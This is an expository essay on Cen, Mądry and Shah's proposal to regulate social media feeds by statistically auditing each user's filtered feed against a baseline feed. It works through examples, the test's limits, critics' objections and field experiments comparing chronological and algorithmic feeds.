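# Cen, Mądry and Shah's User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media

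## The problem and the proposal

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), Sarah H. Cen, Aleksander Mądry and Devavrat Shah propose a way to regulate the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. A platform could still personalize each user's feed, but the feed would have to carry much the same information as a baseline feed of content the user has agreed to see. An outside auditor would check this with a statistical test, without needing the platform's code or anyone's personal data.

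Cen wrote the paper as a doctoral student at MIT with her advisers, Mądry and Shah. According to her department's profile of her (MIT EECS's *Living better with algorithms*), she had worked on radar for self-driving cars before she became curious about when and why algorithms go wrong. The statistical test comes from an earlier paper on auditing feeds that she and Shah published in 2021. Cen's home page lists work with Mądry on how people change their behavior to shape what a recommender shows them later.

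Cen, Mądry and Shah posted the 2023 paper on the preprint server arXiv on 20 April 2023, and Cen's CV of January 2026 still lists it as an arXiv paper. In the April 2024 slides *Regulating & Auditing Social Media Algorithms*, Cen mentioned that the group had run a live audit and was extending the 2021 paper.

### How a platform builds a feed

A feed is the stream of posts that a user scrolls through on an app such as Facebook or Instagram. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three ways of filling it. Under the subscription model, a user sees what the accounts they follow post. Under the network model, which arose when platforms added reshare buttons, the user also sees posts that those accounts reshare. Under the algorithmic model, the platform shows whatever it predicts the user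 will respond to, regardless of who posted it. TikTok's "For You" page is almost purely algorithmic.

Most platforms mix the three. According to X's description of its code (2026), the "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts that machine learning has found elsewhere on the site, and ranks them all with one model.

A fast first pass cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, based mostly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Engagement means anything the platform can record immediately, such as a like, a comment, a reshare or time spent watching. The platform sorts the candidates by score and makes some adjustments, for instance to keep one prolific poster from filling the screen.

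Facebook's 2018 formula for scoring posts, for example, used a machine-learned model to estimate the probability of each kind of interaction between the user and a given post. Facebook multiplied each probability by a weight its staff had set by hand, added up the products, and adjusted the total for how close the user was to the poster.

Ranking has a large effect even when every post comes from an account the user follows, because few people reach the bottom of their feed. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. Cen and her coauthors call this whole system the *filtering algorithm* and its output the *filtered feed*.

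### Why legislators disagree on a standard

Social media platforms create little of what they show, but they decide who sees it. In *Social Media Platforms and the Information Exchange They Run* (2022), Cen, Mądry and Andrew Ilyas compare them to brokers who stand between users, creators and advertisers and take a cut of every transaction. They worry that small design choices have large effects that nobody intended. They say false stories spread during the 2016 US election because promoting content that held users' attention happened to favor fake news.

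Facebook's 2018 formula is another example. The company meant it to bring back posts from friends and family, but according to Narayanan, divisive posts that provoked outrage gained reach.

Episodes like these have persuaded many US lawmakers that platforms need some oversight, but they disagree on what a good feed would contain. Daphne Keller, who directs platform regulation research at Stanford Law School, observes in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* (2025) that Democrats tend to want platforms to take more content down, while Republicans look for ways to make platforms leave it up. She sees that split as a major reason why years of congressional hearings had produced almost no new federal rules.

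States passed their own laws, with opposing aims. California restricted election-related deepfakes. Texas required content moderation to be neutral between viewpoints, so that a platform could remove racist posts only if it also removed anti-racist ones.

Congress has since agreed on some narrower rules, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent when the person depicted asks (Congressional Research Service, *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*, 2026). This is about as close as US politics comes to a shared view of unacceptable content, but it gives no guidance on the rest of the feed.

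### Three legal constraints

Cen and colleagues designed their rule around three features of US law.

Section 230, a provision of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, shields platforms from legal claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. It also protects them when they remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting speech, with narrow exceptions. Courts can apply it even to a law that targets only unlawful material, if fear of the law leads intermediaries to suppress lawful speech too. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Smith v. California* (1959), a case about a bookseller who faced strict liability for stocking an obscene book.

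Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because a company keeps it confidential. Platforms keep their filtering algorithms hidden on this basis, so regulators and researchers usually cannot inspect them.

The third constraint may be weaker than Cen, Mądry and Shah suppose. Narayanan argues that published research already describes the main methods and that platforms would lose no competitive advantage by being open, and X has since put its core ranking code online. But he also complains that companies have disclosed very little about the *effects* of their algorithms, which an outsider can measure without reading any code. Cen, Mądry and Shah ask only for black-box access, meaning that someone can give the algorithm inputs and look at the feeds it returns. This access would be useful even if every platform published its source code.

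### A separate standard for each user

Cen and colleagues reject regulating feeds through a global standard, a single definition of acceptable content that every platform must follow. Such a law might order platforms to remove misinformation, or require that half of each user's election content lean left and half lean right. Besides their legal objections, they argue that a global standard moves the power to define appropriate content from companies to lawmakers and gives users no more say than before. It is also rigid, and a rule written for today's disputes may be obsolete in a few years.

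Requiring platforms to demote bad content does not avoid the problem, even if the content remains available to anyone who looks for it. As Keller noted in an earlier essay, *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021), the Supreme Court applies the same strict scrutiny to laws that burden speech because of its content as to laws that ban speech for that reason.

Cen, Mądry and Shah propose that a regulator instead compare each user's filtered feed with that same user's baseline feed and require the two to carry similar information. A platform could comply even if two users with different baselines had very different feeds. No official would have to decide whether a post is true, harmful or balanced.

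Cen, Mądry and Shah took encouragement from Keller, who had argued that laws giving users more control over what they see avoid many constitutional difficulties. She thought a speaker who loses reach under such a law has little ground for complaint, because other people have chosen not to listen. But Keller was writing about user control in general. Cen, Mądry and Shah added the idea of holding a platform's choices close to a baseline, and whether that is lawful is a separate question.

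Cen, Mądry and Shah openly accept a drawback of this approach. Someone who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories, and a platform that shows them more is complying with the rule. Cen and colleagues recommend adding other regulations for outcomes that everyone agrees are bad.

### The baseline feed

The definition divides content into two pools. A user's *baseline pool* holds what the user has consented to see, including updates from friends, articles on pages the user subscribes to and posts by influencers the user follows. The *injected pool* holds everything the platform may add without that consent, such as advertisements, suggested posts and recommended products. The filtered feed can draw on both pools, while the default baseline feed draws only on the baseline pool.

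In the paper's notation, **x** stands for the inputs that describe a user, including past behavior and the content available at the time. The filtering algorithm F turns **x** into a feed of *m* items, and the baseline algorithm B turns the same **x** into another feed of *m* items. By default, B draws each item at random from the baseline pool, with every post there equally likely on every draw.

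Suppose a user named Maya follows 12 friends, her local newspaper and a cycling coach. Together they have shared 100 posts since she last looked, and her feed has room for 30. The figures below are invented. The baseline column shows the average over many random draws.

| Source | Posts available | Baseline feed | Filtered feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 friends | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Local newspaper | 50 | 15 | 3 |
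| Cycling coach | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Suggested posts from strangers | many | 0 | 8 |
| Advertisements | many | 0 | 4 |

Maya watches cycling videos to the end and scrolls past council news, and the platform has filled her feed accordingly. Twelve of the 30 items come from sources she never chose. That alone does not break the rule, which concerns information and doesn't limit the amount of injected content. The eight suggested posts could partly make up for the missing newspaper articles if they dealt with local affairs, but eight more cycling videos would take her feed further from its baseline. The distance allowed depends on the test and on how the auditor describes a post's content.

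A familiar real-world example of a baseline is the chronological timeline, which on Twitter (now X) showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The default draw is similar, but where a timeline of 30 items would show Maya the latest 30 posts, the draw picks 30 at random from all 100. Each pick is independent, so the same post can come up twice, and at least one repeat is almost certain. Nobody would want to read such a feed, but it is only meant for the auditor to use as a comparison.

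Reshares are a harder case. Twitter's old timeline included strangers' posts if an account the user followed had retweeted them. The paper's list of examples doesn't settle whether Maya consented to such posts when she followed her friends. On a platform where much of the traffic is reshares, the answer would change the baseline a good deal.

The word "user-driven" can also mislead. Nobody asks Maya what she wants in her feed. Her follows and subscriptions are treated as her consent, and how well they express what she wants is an open question. She also doesn't choose how much weight each account gets. She follows 14 accounts, but half of her baseline comes from the newspaper because it posts so often. A baseline algorithm that first chose an account at random and then one of its posts would give the newspaper about two places out of 30 and her friends about 26. Both procedures respect her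 choices about whom to follow, but a filtered feed could be close to one baseline and far from the other.

The framework allows this sort of substitution. Cen and colleagues assume only that the platform gives the auditor black-box access to some baseline algorithm, and they offer the uniform draw as a default. A regulator could instead require a baseline built on users' stated preferences, such as the topics they name or the mix of news and friends they choose. A service like TikTok may need an alternative like this, since the default has nothing to draw from when a user follows nobody.

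The same freedom allows someone other than the user to set the baseline. In her 2024 slides, Cen suggested a variant for fighting disinformation, in which the auditor compares a feed personalized from all sources with one personalized from whitelisted sources only. The method of comparison is the same, but whoever writes the whitelist sets the standard. Because the platform supplies B, a regulator who left the choice of baseline open would let the company choose the standard for its own feed.

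## How the audit compares a feed with its baseline

Cen and Shah designed the statistical test for a slightly different purpose in their 2021 paper on counterfactual regulation, which requires an algorithm to behave similarly under two specified inputs. For example, a law might require that two users who are identical except for their race see similar job advertisements. The auditor would run the filtering algorithm on both users and compare their feeds.

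In the 2023 paper, the audit compares two feeds for the same user, one from the filtering algorithm and one from the baseline algorithm. The idea of a baseline predates both published papers, and Huleihel and Refael trace it to a 2020 draft of Cen and Shah's work in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2024). *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, a poster by Cen, Mądry and Shah, presents the baseline as one example of a rule that the 2021 procedure could enforce.

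### When two feeds count as similar

Two feeds can contain different posts and still leave a reader with much the same picture of the world. Cen and Shah call this kind of similarity *decision robustness* and explain it with a thought experiment in which Maya lives in two identical worlds, reading her filtered feed in one and her baseline feed in the other. She then faces the same choices in both, such as where to eat, what shoes to buy and whom to vote for. An observer sees both sets of decisions but doesn't know which world each came from. If the feeds are decision-robust, the observer can't confidently tell which is which, whatever choices she faced.

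The auditor doesn't have to run this experiment, which would be impossible, but does have to assume something about how people learn from a feed, because a stubborn person decides the same way after either feed, while an impressionable one may not. Cen (2024), in the thesis defense slides *Paths to AI Accountability*, considers studying real users, which is expensive, and picking a representative user, who would represent many others poorly. She and Shah instead chose the worst case, a hypothetical "most gullible user."

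This user treats the feed as a fair sample of the world and forms beliefs from it using the minimum-variance unbiased estimator, which varies least from sample to sample among estimators that are right on average. Cen and Shah proved that when people choose among a finite number of options and start with a default, this user is the most likely to abandon the default after seeing a given feed. If the feed and its baseline would affect this user similarly, they should also affect everyone else similarly.

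The name is a bit misleading, since some real people overreact far more than a good statistician would. But overreacting also magnifies chance differences between feeds, so their decisions would not reveal a feed's source any better than the statistician's would. Decisions based on a feed can't contain more information about its source than the feed does, so the auditor can ignore users and test the feeds directly.

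Cen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two coins, each flipped ten times. If one lands heads five times and the other seven, nobody can confidently say that the coins differ, and two people who relied on those flips would often make the same decision.

For feeds, θ plays the role of the coin's bias. It is a list of numbers describing the distribution that the posts come from. The auditor picks a model family Θ, the set of distributions under consideration, and tests whether the two feeds could share one value of θ. The filtering algorithm counts as decision-robust for an input if the "uniformly most powerful unbiased" test can't reject that possibility. An unbiased test is at least as likely to flag a difference when the distributions differ as when they match. The uniformly most powerful of these tests is the most likely to detect a real difference at a given rate of false positives.

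### The procedure

The auditor starts with *n* inputs, each describing a hypothetical user. These can be synthetic, which is why the audit needs no personal data. The auditor also sets α, the false positive rate, which is the chance that the test fails a feed that in truth comes from the same distribution as the baseline. For each input, the audit then goes as follows:

1. The platform runs both algorithms on the input and gives the auditor one feed of *m* posts from each.
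2. The auditor shuffles the two feeds, so that it is no longer clear which is the baseline.
3. For each feed, the auditor finds the distribution in Θ that makes its posts most probable. These maximum likelihood estimates are θ′ and θ″.
4. The auditor computes the distance (θ′ − θ″)ᵀ I(θ) (θ′ − θ″) twice, once with I taken at θ′ and once at θ″.
5. If either distance exceeds (2/*m*) χ²ᵣ(1 − α), the platform fails the entire audit. Otherwise the auditor moves on to the next input.

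I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a feed's content reveals the distribution it came from. It is lower when the content is more varied, so the same gap between two estimates is weaker evidence of a difference in a more varied feed.

The threshold comes from the size of the random error. An estimate from *m* posts has a variance of roughly 1/*m* divided by the Fisher information, and the difference between two independent estimates has twice that variance. If both feeds have the same source, the distance is distributed approximately like 2/*m* times a chi-squared variable with *r* degrees of freedom, where *r* is the number of parameters in θ. The term χ²ᵣ(1 − α) is the value that this variable exceeds with probability α.

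The 2023 version added the shuffling and the second distance. Shuffling doesn't change the verdict, because an auditor who measures the distance both ways gets the same answer whichever feed comes first. It matters only for the interpretation, where the observer isn't supposed to know which feed is which. The second distance does matter, as Maya's feed shows.

Suppose the auditor looks only at the share of posts about cycling, which is 3 in 30 in a typical baseline feed and 9 in 30 in the user's filtered feed. The distance is the squared gap between the two shares, 0.04, multiplied by the Fisher information, which is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a share *p*. This gives 0.04/0.09, or 0.444, using the baseline's share and 0.19 using the filtered feed's share. With α at 0.01 the threshold is 0.442, so the platform narrowly fails, though it would have passed if the auditor had used only the filtered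 feed's share.

The platform fails more clearly on local news, which makes up 15 of the 30 baseline posts and 3 of the 30 filtered ones. But if the eight suggested posts from strangers were about local news, the count in the filtered feed would rise to 11 and the distance would drop below 0.08. The platform would then pass that part of the test comfortably while showing Maya hardly any posts from the newspaper she chose to follow.

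### What the theorem guarantees

According to Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper, if both feeds come from the same distribution, the test raises a false alarm with probability at most α as the feeds become infinitely long. When θ has a single parameter, the test is also the most powerful unbiased test in that limit. Cen and colleagues don't claim this for more parameters, because finding the best test is then hard. They describe the audit as enforcing "asymptotic, approximate decision robustness."

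The theorem assumes that the posts in each feed are independent draws from one distribution in a regular exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. The appendix also requires the parameter set Θ to be both compact and open, which is impossible for a nonempty set of real vectors. This looks like a mistake, and the usual fix is to let Θ be closed and bounded, with the true parameter value in its interior.

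A more practical problem is that the theorem covers a slightly different test from the one in the procedure. The theorem's test evaluates the Fisher information at the midpoint between the two true parameters, which an auditor doesn't know and has to replace with estimates. The difference should vanish in very long feeds, but it can be large in a feed of ordinary length. Suppose 10% of the baseline pool is about cycling and the platform copies the baseline algorithm. With 30 posts and α at 0.01, the theorem's version fails this platform about 2% of the time. The procedure as written fails it more than 10% of the time, mostly when one of the two feeds happens to contain very few cycling posts.

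The guarantee limits how often the auditor wrongly accuses a platform, but not how often the auditor misses a real difference. Even the most powerful test can miss most violations if it has too little data.

### How much difference the test allows

Cen (2023), in the talk *Design & Governance of Data-Driven Algorithms*, asked how much data an audit needs. A simple case gives a rough idea of how much this audit needs. Suppose the auditor gives each post a single score for political leaning, and the scores in both feeds follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, so only the averages can differ. The Fisher information is then 1 whatever the average is, and the platform fails if the two averages differ by more than the square root of (2/*m*) χ²₁(1 − α).

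With 30 posts and α at 0.01, the averages may differ by 0.665 standard deviations. A shift that large is easy to notice. If half the posts in the baseline lie to the right of a midpoint, about three quarters of those in the shifted feed do.

This is the gap between the two feeds' averages, which vary by chance, so the underlying distributions may differ by more or less. If they differ by 0.5 standard deviations, the audit detects the difference only about 26% of the time.

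| Posts per feed | Allowed gap, α = 0.01 | Chance of catching a true gap of 0.5 | Allowed gap, α = 0.001 | Chance of catching a true gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 7% | 1.47 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.665 | 26% | 0.85 | 9% |
| 120 | 0.33 | 90% | 0.42 | 72% |
| 300 | 0.21 | over 99% | 0.27 | over 99% |

The two values of α correspond to audits of different sizes. For an audit of *n* inputs, Cen and colleagues cap α at 1/*n* to keep *n*α, which they call the cumulative false positive rate, at or below 1. The strictest test they allow therefore becomes more lenient toward each user as the audit covers more users, with α falling from 0.01 for 100 inputs to 0.001 for 1,000.

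Even with α at its cap of 1/*n*, a platform whose feeds come from the same distribution as the baseline would fail at least one of 100 independent tests about 63% of the time. To keep that risk to 5%, a regulator would need an α of about 0.0005, which would increase the allowed gap at 30 posts to 0.90.

Cen and colleagues reply in a footnote that a platform can run the audit on itself beforehand and be certain of passing. On this view, α only sets the permitted distance. But the platform can be certain only if it knows the inputs in advance and the auditor reuses the same random draw of the baseline. A fresh draw could change the result, and a platform that knows the inputs can prepare for them.

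The audit is more likely to detect distortions that affect many users. If the same gap of 0.5 appears for 10 of 100 inputs, the audit has about a 95% chance of detecting at least one with 30 posts and α at 0.01. A distortion that affects only one or two of the tested users will probably go undetected.

So the tolerance depends on α and the length of the feed, and nobody decides how much influence over a user is acceptable. The same filtering algorithm could pass with a feed of 30 posts and fail with 300, although a longer feed doesn't make a given slant any worse. At 3,000 posts, a platform would fail the test for a gap of 0.07, which hardly any reader would notice.

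Passing is therefore weak evidence that two feeds are similar, because the auditor may simply have had too few posts to see a difference. The feeds still count as decision-robust under the paper's definition, which requires only that the test cannot tell them apart. That may be good enough for one person reading one feed, but a shift too small to detect in Maya's feed could still sway an election if the platform applied it to millions of people. The auditor could look for such a shift by pooling many feeds. Cen and colleagues say the analysis extends easily to several feeds, but their procedure tests each input separately.

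### What the test cannot see

The test doesn't depend on the order of posts. If a platform moved all of Maya's newspaper articles to the bottom of her feed, the estimates would stay the same, even though few people scroll that far. This is a serious weakness in a test of systems that mainly rank posts. An auditor could examine only the first ten posts, but the allowed gap would then widen to 1.15 standard deviations.

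The posts in a real feed also aren't drawn independently. For example, platforms limit how many posts from one account appear in a row, so one choice affects the next. The threshold is then based on the wrong amount of random error, so α no longer gives the true rate of false alarms.

The framework doesn't require officials to judge whether a post is true or harmful, but someone still has to choose which differences between posts to measure. Cen and colleagues leave the selection of α, the inputs and Θ outside the scope of their paper, though they recommend multivariate normal distributions or another exponential family for Θ. These choices can decide the outcome of an audit. For example, an auditor who compares only average political leaning would see no difference between a feed of moderates and a feed split evenly between the far left and the far right.

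Measuring more features helps only up to a point, because the threshold rises with the number of parameters. With ten unrelated features instead of one, the allowed gap in any single feature grows from 0.665 to 1.24 standard deviations at 30 posts, if the other nine match. A full multivariate normal model also requires estimating how the features vary together, and with 30 posts and 30 or more features, the maximum likelihood estimate doesn't exist. Modern systems often describe a text with hundreds of numbers, so an auditor would have to reduce these to a few first.

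The choice of inputs matters just as much, since the audit's results don't cover users it didn't test. Cen lists this as a limitation in her defense slides, along with the lack of guarantees for feeds of finite length. She thought finite-sample guarantees were probably achievable, and said the group was exploring how to choose inputs.

Finally, the auditor depends on the platform for both feeds. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, argue that regulators can't enforce rules on AI without a systematic way to test compliance, and they connect black-box auditing in general with hypothesis testing. Cen's April 2024 slides note that black-box access lets an auditor test situations that haven't come up yet, which isn't possible with past data alone. But no statistical test can show that the feeds a platform hands over are the ones its users get. Huleihel and Refael point out that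 an uncooperative platform could choose to comply only during tests.

### Is the worst case too strict?

Huleihel and Refael also think that basing the test on the most gullible user makes it too sensitive. They argue that such a user may be unrealistically easy to influence, so the auditor would raise too many false alarms, and that hostile actors could fool the auditor by creating fake accounts that behave even more gullibly. They also worry that nobody could change their mind gradually, because the audit would report a violation as soon as the most gullible user's opinion moved slightly.

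In the worked example, at ordinary feed lengths, the test misses a gap of half a standard deviation about three times out of four, so it is hardly oversensitive. The complaint of oversensitivity is stronger for very long feeds, where trivial differences make a feed fail, and for feeds in which some kinds of content are rare, where the procedure raises excess false alarms. But those excess alarms come from estimating the Fisher information with too few posts, and would remain whatever one assumed about users.

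The fake-account objection doesn't fit the 2023 procedure well. The gullible user there is a formula, and the auditor can invent every input, so a fake account has nothing to influence. Huleihel and Refael themselves say that this user comes from the model, not the data. Their point about gradual change is also doubtful, because the audit compares two feeds produced from the same input and never compares Maya's current opinions with her old ones. If she starts following new accounts, her baseline changes too.

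Cen, Mądry and Shah's own method is still useful because it deals with two of the problems above. It averages the platform's influence over a set of users and follows their feeds over time, treating each piece of content as dependent on the one before. It also requires the auditor to state in advance which differences are small enough to accept and which are large enough to reject. That choice determines how much data the audit needs, and it lets a regulator see and dispute the judgment about how much influence is acceptable.

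This approach also has drawbacks. The platform must supply anonymized feeds from its users over a period of time, which is more than Cen and colleagues ask for. An average can also hide serious harm to a small group, which a worst-case test is at least designed to catch.

### From theory to practice

The live audit that Cen mentioned in April 2024 could have shown how much these problems matter in practice, but she did not name a platform or give any results in her slides. Her defense slides from that August cover the procedure, theorems and limitations, but also contain no results from a live audit. The abstract of Cen's thesis, also titled *Paths to AI Accountability*, lists the social media audit as one of three case studies in measuring AI systems and describes separate work on how a lack of access can hinder auditors.

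Morosini, Cen, Mądry and colleagues (2026) address the difficulty of auditing with black-box access alone in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Agents that browsed as ordinary accounts could collect filtered feeds without the platform's help, and the platform would find it harder to behave differently during an audit. The auditor could also build the baseline feed from the posts of every account that an agent follows.

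## What the rule would do to platforms and users

Platforms personalize feeds to keep people on the app, so a rule that ties each feed to a baseline could cost them money and deprive users of recommendations they enjoy. Cen and colleagues argue that neither harm is inevitable, and that the rule would give platforms a reason to show more varied content. Their formulas don't support the claim about variety. Experiments with real users raise a different problem, that the platform's algorithm helps shape the baseline.

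### The cost of auditing

Let R be whatever the platform wants to maximize for a user, such as revenue, engagement, content quality or some mix of these. The *cost of auditing* is the highest R the platform could get from any feed, minus the highest R it could get from a feed that passes the audit. The cost is zero if at least one of the platform's best feeds passes.

Under Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper, this cost is zero for every user if feeds have finite length and three conditions hold. First, some of the parameters that describe a feed must have no effect on R. Second, the platform must be able to make the Fisher information as small as it likes by changing those parameters. Third, enough posts must be available to build the resulting feed.

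In a simple example from 2021, Cen and Shah suppose that each post has one score, the scores follow a normal distribution, and revenue depends on their mean but not their variance. The Fisher information is 1/σ² for the mean and 1/(2σ⁴) for the variance, so both values shrink as the feed becomes more varied. The platform can keep its profitable mean and add posts on either side of it until the auditor can no longer be confident that the two feeds differ. Cen and her coauthors conclude that the audit rewards variety and gives platforms no incentive to create echo chambers.

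Cen, Mądry and Shah simulated audits of feeds in which each post is an estimate of today's temperature. The baseline scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each feed has 30 posts, and α is 0.01. For each combination of mean and variance in the filtered feed, they ran 1,000 audits and recorded how many failed. Failures became more common as the filtered feed moved away from the baseline, but at a mean of 0.5, a slightly higher variance raised the pass rate. They assume that revenue rises as the feed's mean moves away from the baseline, then falls once the posts are no longer relevant to the user. On that assumption, a little extra variety would let the platform move closer to its most profitable mean.

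### Does variety buy room to personalize?

The proof of Proposition 1 adds the same variety to both feeds. This made sense in 2021, when the platform produced both. In the 2023 audit, one feed is the baseline, which the platform can't make more varied unless the regulator lets it design the baseline algorithm. The proof still refers to a second input, **x**′, although that audit runs both algorithms on a single input.

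In the paper's own example, with 30 posts, α set to 0.01 and two parameters to estimate, the threshold is 0.614. If the means differ by 1 and both feeds have a variance of 1, the distance is 1 and the platform fails. If both variances rise to 2 while the means still differ by 1, the distance falls to 0.5 and the platform passes.

Now hold the baseline at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and give the filtered feed a mean of μ and a variance of *s*. Leaving sampling error aside, the audit's two distances are:

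- μ² + (*s* − 1)²/2, with the Fisher information taken from the baseline feed
- μ²/*s* + (*s* − 1)²/(2*s*²), with the Fisher information taken from the filtered feed

Both distances must be at most 0.614. When *s* is above 1, the first distance is always larger than the second, and it grows with *s*. The table gives the largest mean the platform can choose and still pass. The last column shows what would happen if the auditor computed only the second distance.

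| Variance of filtered feed | Largest mean, both distances | Largest mean, second distance only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The platform has the most leeway when its feed is exactly as varied as the baseline. Adding variety to a narrower feed helps the platform up to that point, then counts against it. In the last column, more variety always helps, and enough of it would excuse any difference in means. Cen and her coauthors closed that loophole in 2023 by adding a second distance, but this also removed the incentive they describe.

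If Cen, Mądry and Shah's simulation ran the published procedure, the small gain they found probably comes from sampling error. The sample variance of 30 posts is often well above or below the true variance. When the filtered feed's sample variance is low by chance, its Fisher information is high and the platform is more likely to fail the audit. A slightly higher true variance makes such samples less common.

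Proposition 1 may still be true, since it is only a claim that suitable conditions exist. For example, a platform whose most profitable feed already resembles the baseline loses nothing. But the conditions in the proof don't guarantee a zero cost here. If revenue peaks at a mean of 1, that feed fails the audit however varied it is, because μ² alone exceeds the threshold.

How much revenue the platform then loses depends on the length of the feed. In an invented example, revenue is 1 + 2*d* − *d*², where *d* is the distance between the means, and it peaks at 2 when *d* = 1. With 30 posts, the platform can reach a distance of at most 0.78 and loses about 2% of its maximum revenue. With 300 posts, the largest distance is 0.25 and the loss is about 28%.

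### The user who follows conspiracy theorists

One objection is that such a user will go on seeing conspiracy theories. Cen and colleagues respond with Keller's question of whether the law should stop platforms from giving people legal content that their behavior shows they want. They also argue that returning some control to users is worthwhile in itself, since platforms now hold so much of the power.

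Later in the paper, Cen, Mądry and Shah are more hopeful and suggest that the audit would encourage a platform to show this user some differing views. Suppose that, in the one-feature version of the test, 27 of the 30 posts in the user's baseline promote conspiracy theories. With α at 0.01, the filtered feed passes if it has 22 to 29 such posts, so the platform could replace five of the 27 but not six. The rule would therefore also restrain a platform that wanted to show this user more varied posts.

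The same calculation also protects users whose baseline contains few posts promoting conspiracy theories. If only three of the 30 baseline posts do so, the platform can show at most eight. The rule would therefore slow a platform that was drawing a user into this material, as long as the user's baseline didn't change.

### What happens when people switch feeds

A platform can nearly always pass the audit by showing the baseline feed itself, so the loss from doing that is a rough upper limit on the loss from auditing. No one has tested the random draw that Cen and her coauthors propose, but several experiments have used the similar chronological feed.

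The largest such experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting users from the default algorithm to a reverse-chronological feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. The switch had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

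That result suggests platforms could lose revenue, although time spent is only a proxy for it. The default baseline contains no advertisements, so a platform that showed it exactly would also lose its advertising income. The results for users are mixed, since a feed of what they chose to follow was less uncivil but less reliable.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users what they thought of the posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, without advertisements.

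The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the other political side. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading them. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political tweets lower, by 0.18. This evidence suggests that holding Twitter closer to the baseline would have made users like their feeds only slightly less overall, and would have improved the political part. But participants reacted to about 20 tweets at one moment, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

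The newest of these experiments followed people for longer. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid US users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

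Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification and their feelings about the two parties didn't change. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views, and engagement fell by about 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

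Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts in participants' chronological and algorithmic feeds, so the audit can be tried on realistic numbers. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the average chronological feed and 11.3% in the average algorithmic one. With α at 0.01, a gap of that size would pass the audit if each feed had 30 posts but fail if each had 100. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, and the audit would need feeds of about 2,650 posts to flag that difference. These are averages, and some people's feeds must have differed by much more. Still, for a typical user, an algorithm that changed political opinions could have passed an audit of its political slant.

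The order of posts can also matter. Gauthier and colleagues cite a separate experiment on X in which moving hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down the algorithmic feed changed how people felt about the other party. The audit ignores order, so it wouldn't detect a platform that reordered the same set of posts in this way.

### When the algorithm changes the baseline

Turning the algorithm on changed opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

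This affects the standard Cen and her coauthors want to use. After seven weeks, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm with those of people who had stayed off it. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for those who had switched, which implies about 24%, compared with about 15% for those who had not.

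With 30 posts and α at 0.01, a baseline of 15% conservative posts allows the filtered feed to contain up to about 39%, and a baseline of 24% allows up to about 52%. The platform could pass every audit while its recommendations shifted the baseline, and each shift would allow a further one.

The estimate is uncertain because it relies on the few hundred participants who ran a browser extension at the end of the study. People who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand may also respond differently from those who hadn't. But the mechanism is plausible on any platform that recommends accounts, and Milli and colleagues list it as a limitation of their comparison with a chronological feed.

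A regulator could ask for a baseline that leaves out accounts the user discovered through the platform's recommendations, but that would also discard many accounts people are glad to have found. Another option is to keep an older copy of each test user's list of follows and check the feed against both versions, which would at least reveal the drift.

### Does behavior reveal what people want?

Even without recommendations, what people do on a platform depends partly on how they expect its algorithm to respond. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game in which the platform commits to an algorithm and the user, who knows how it works, decides how to respond with future recommendations in mind. This can help the platform at first, if the two sides want similar things, because the user reveals information the platform would otherwise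 miss. But the data reflect how the user behaves under that algorithm, so they can mislead a platform that wants to predict behavior under another one.

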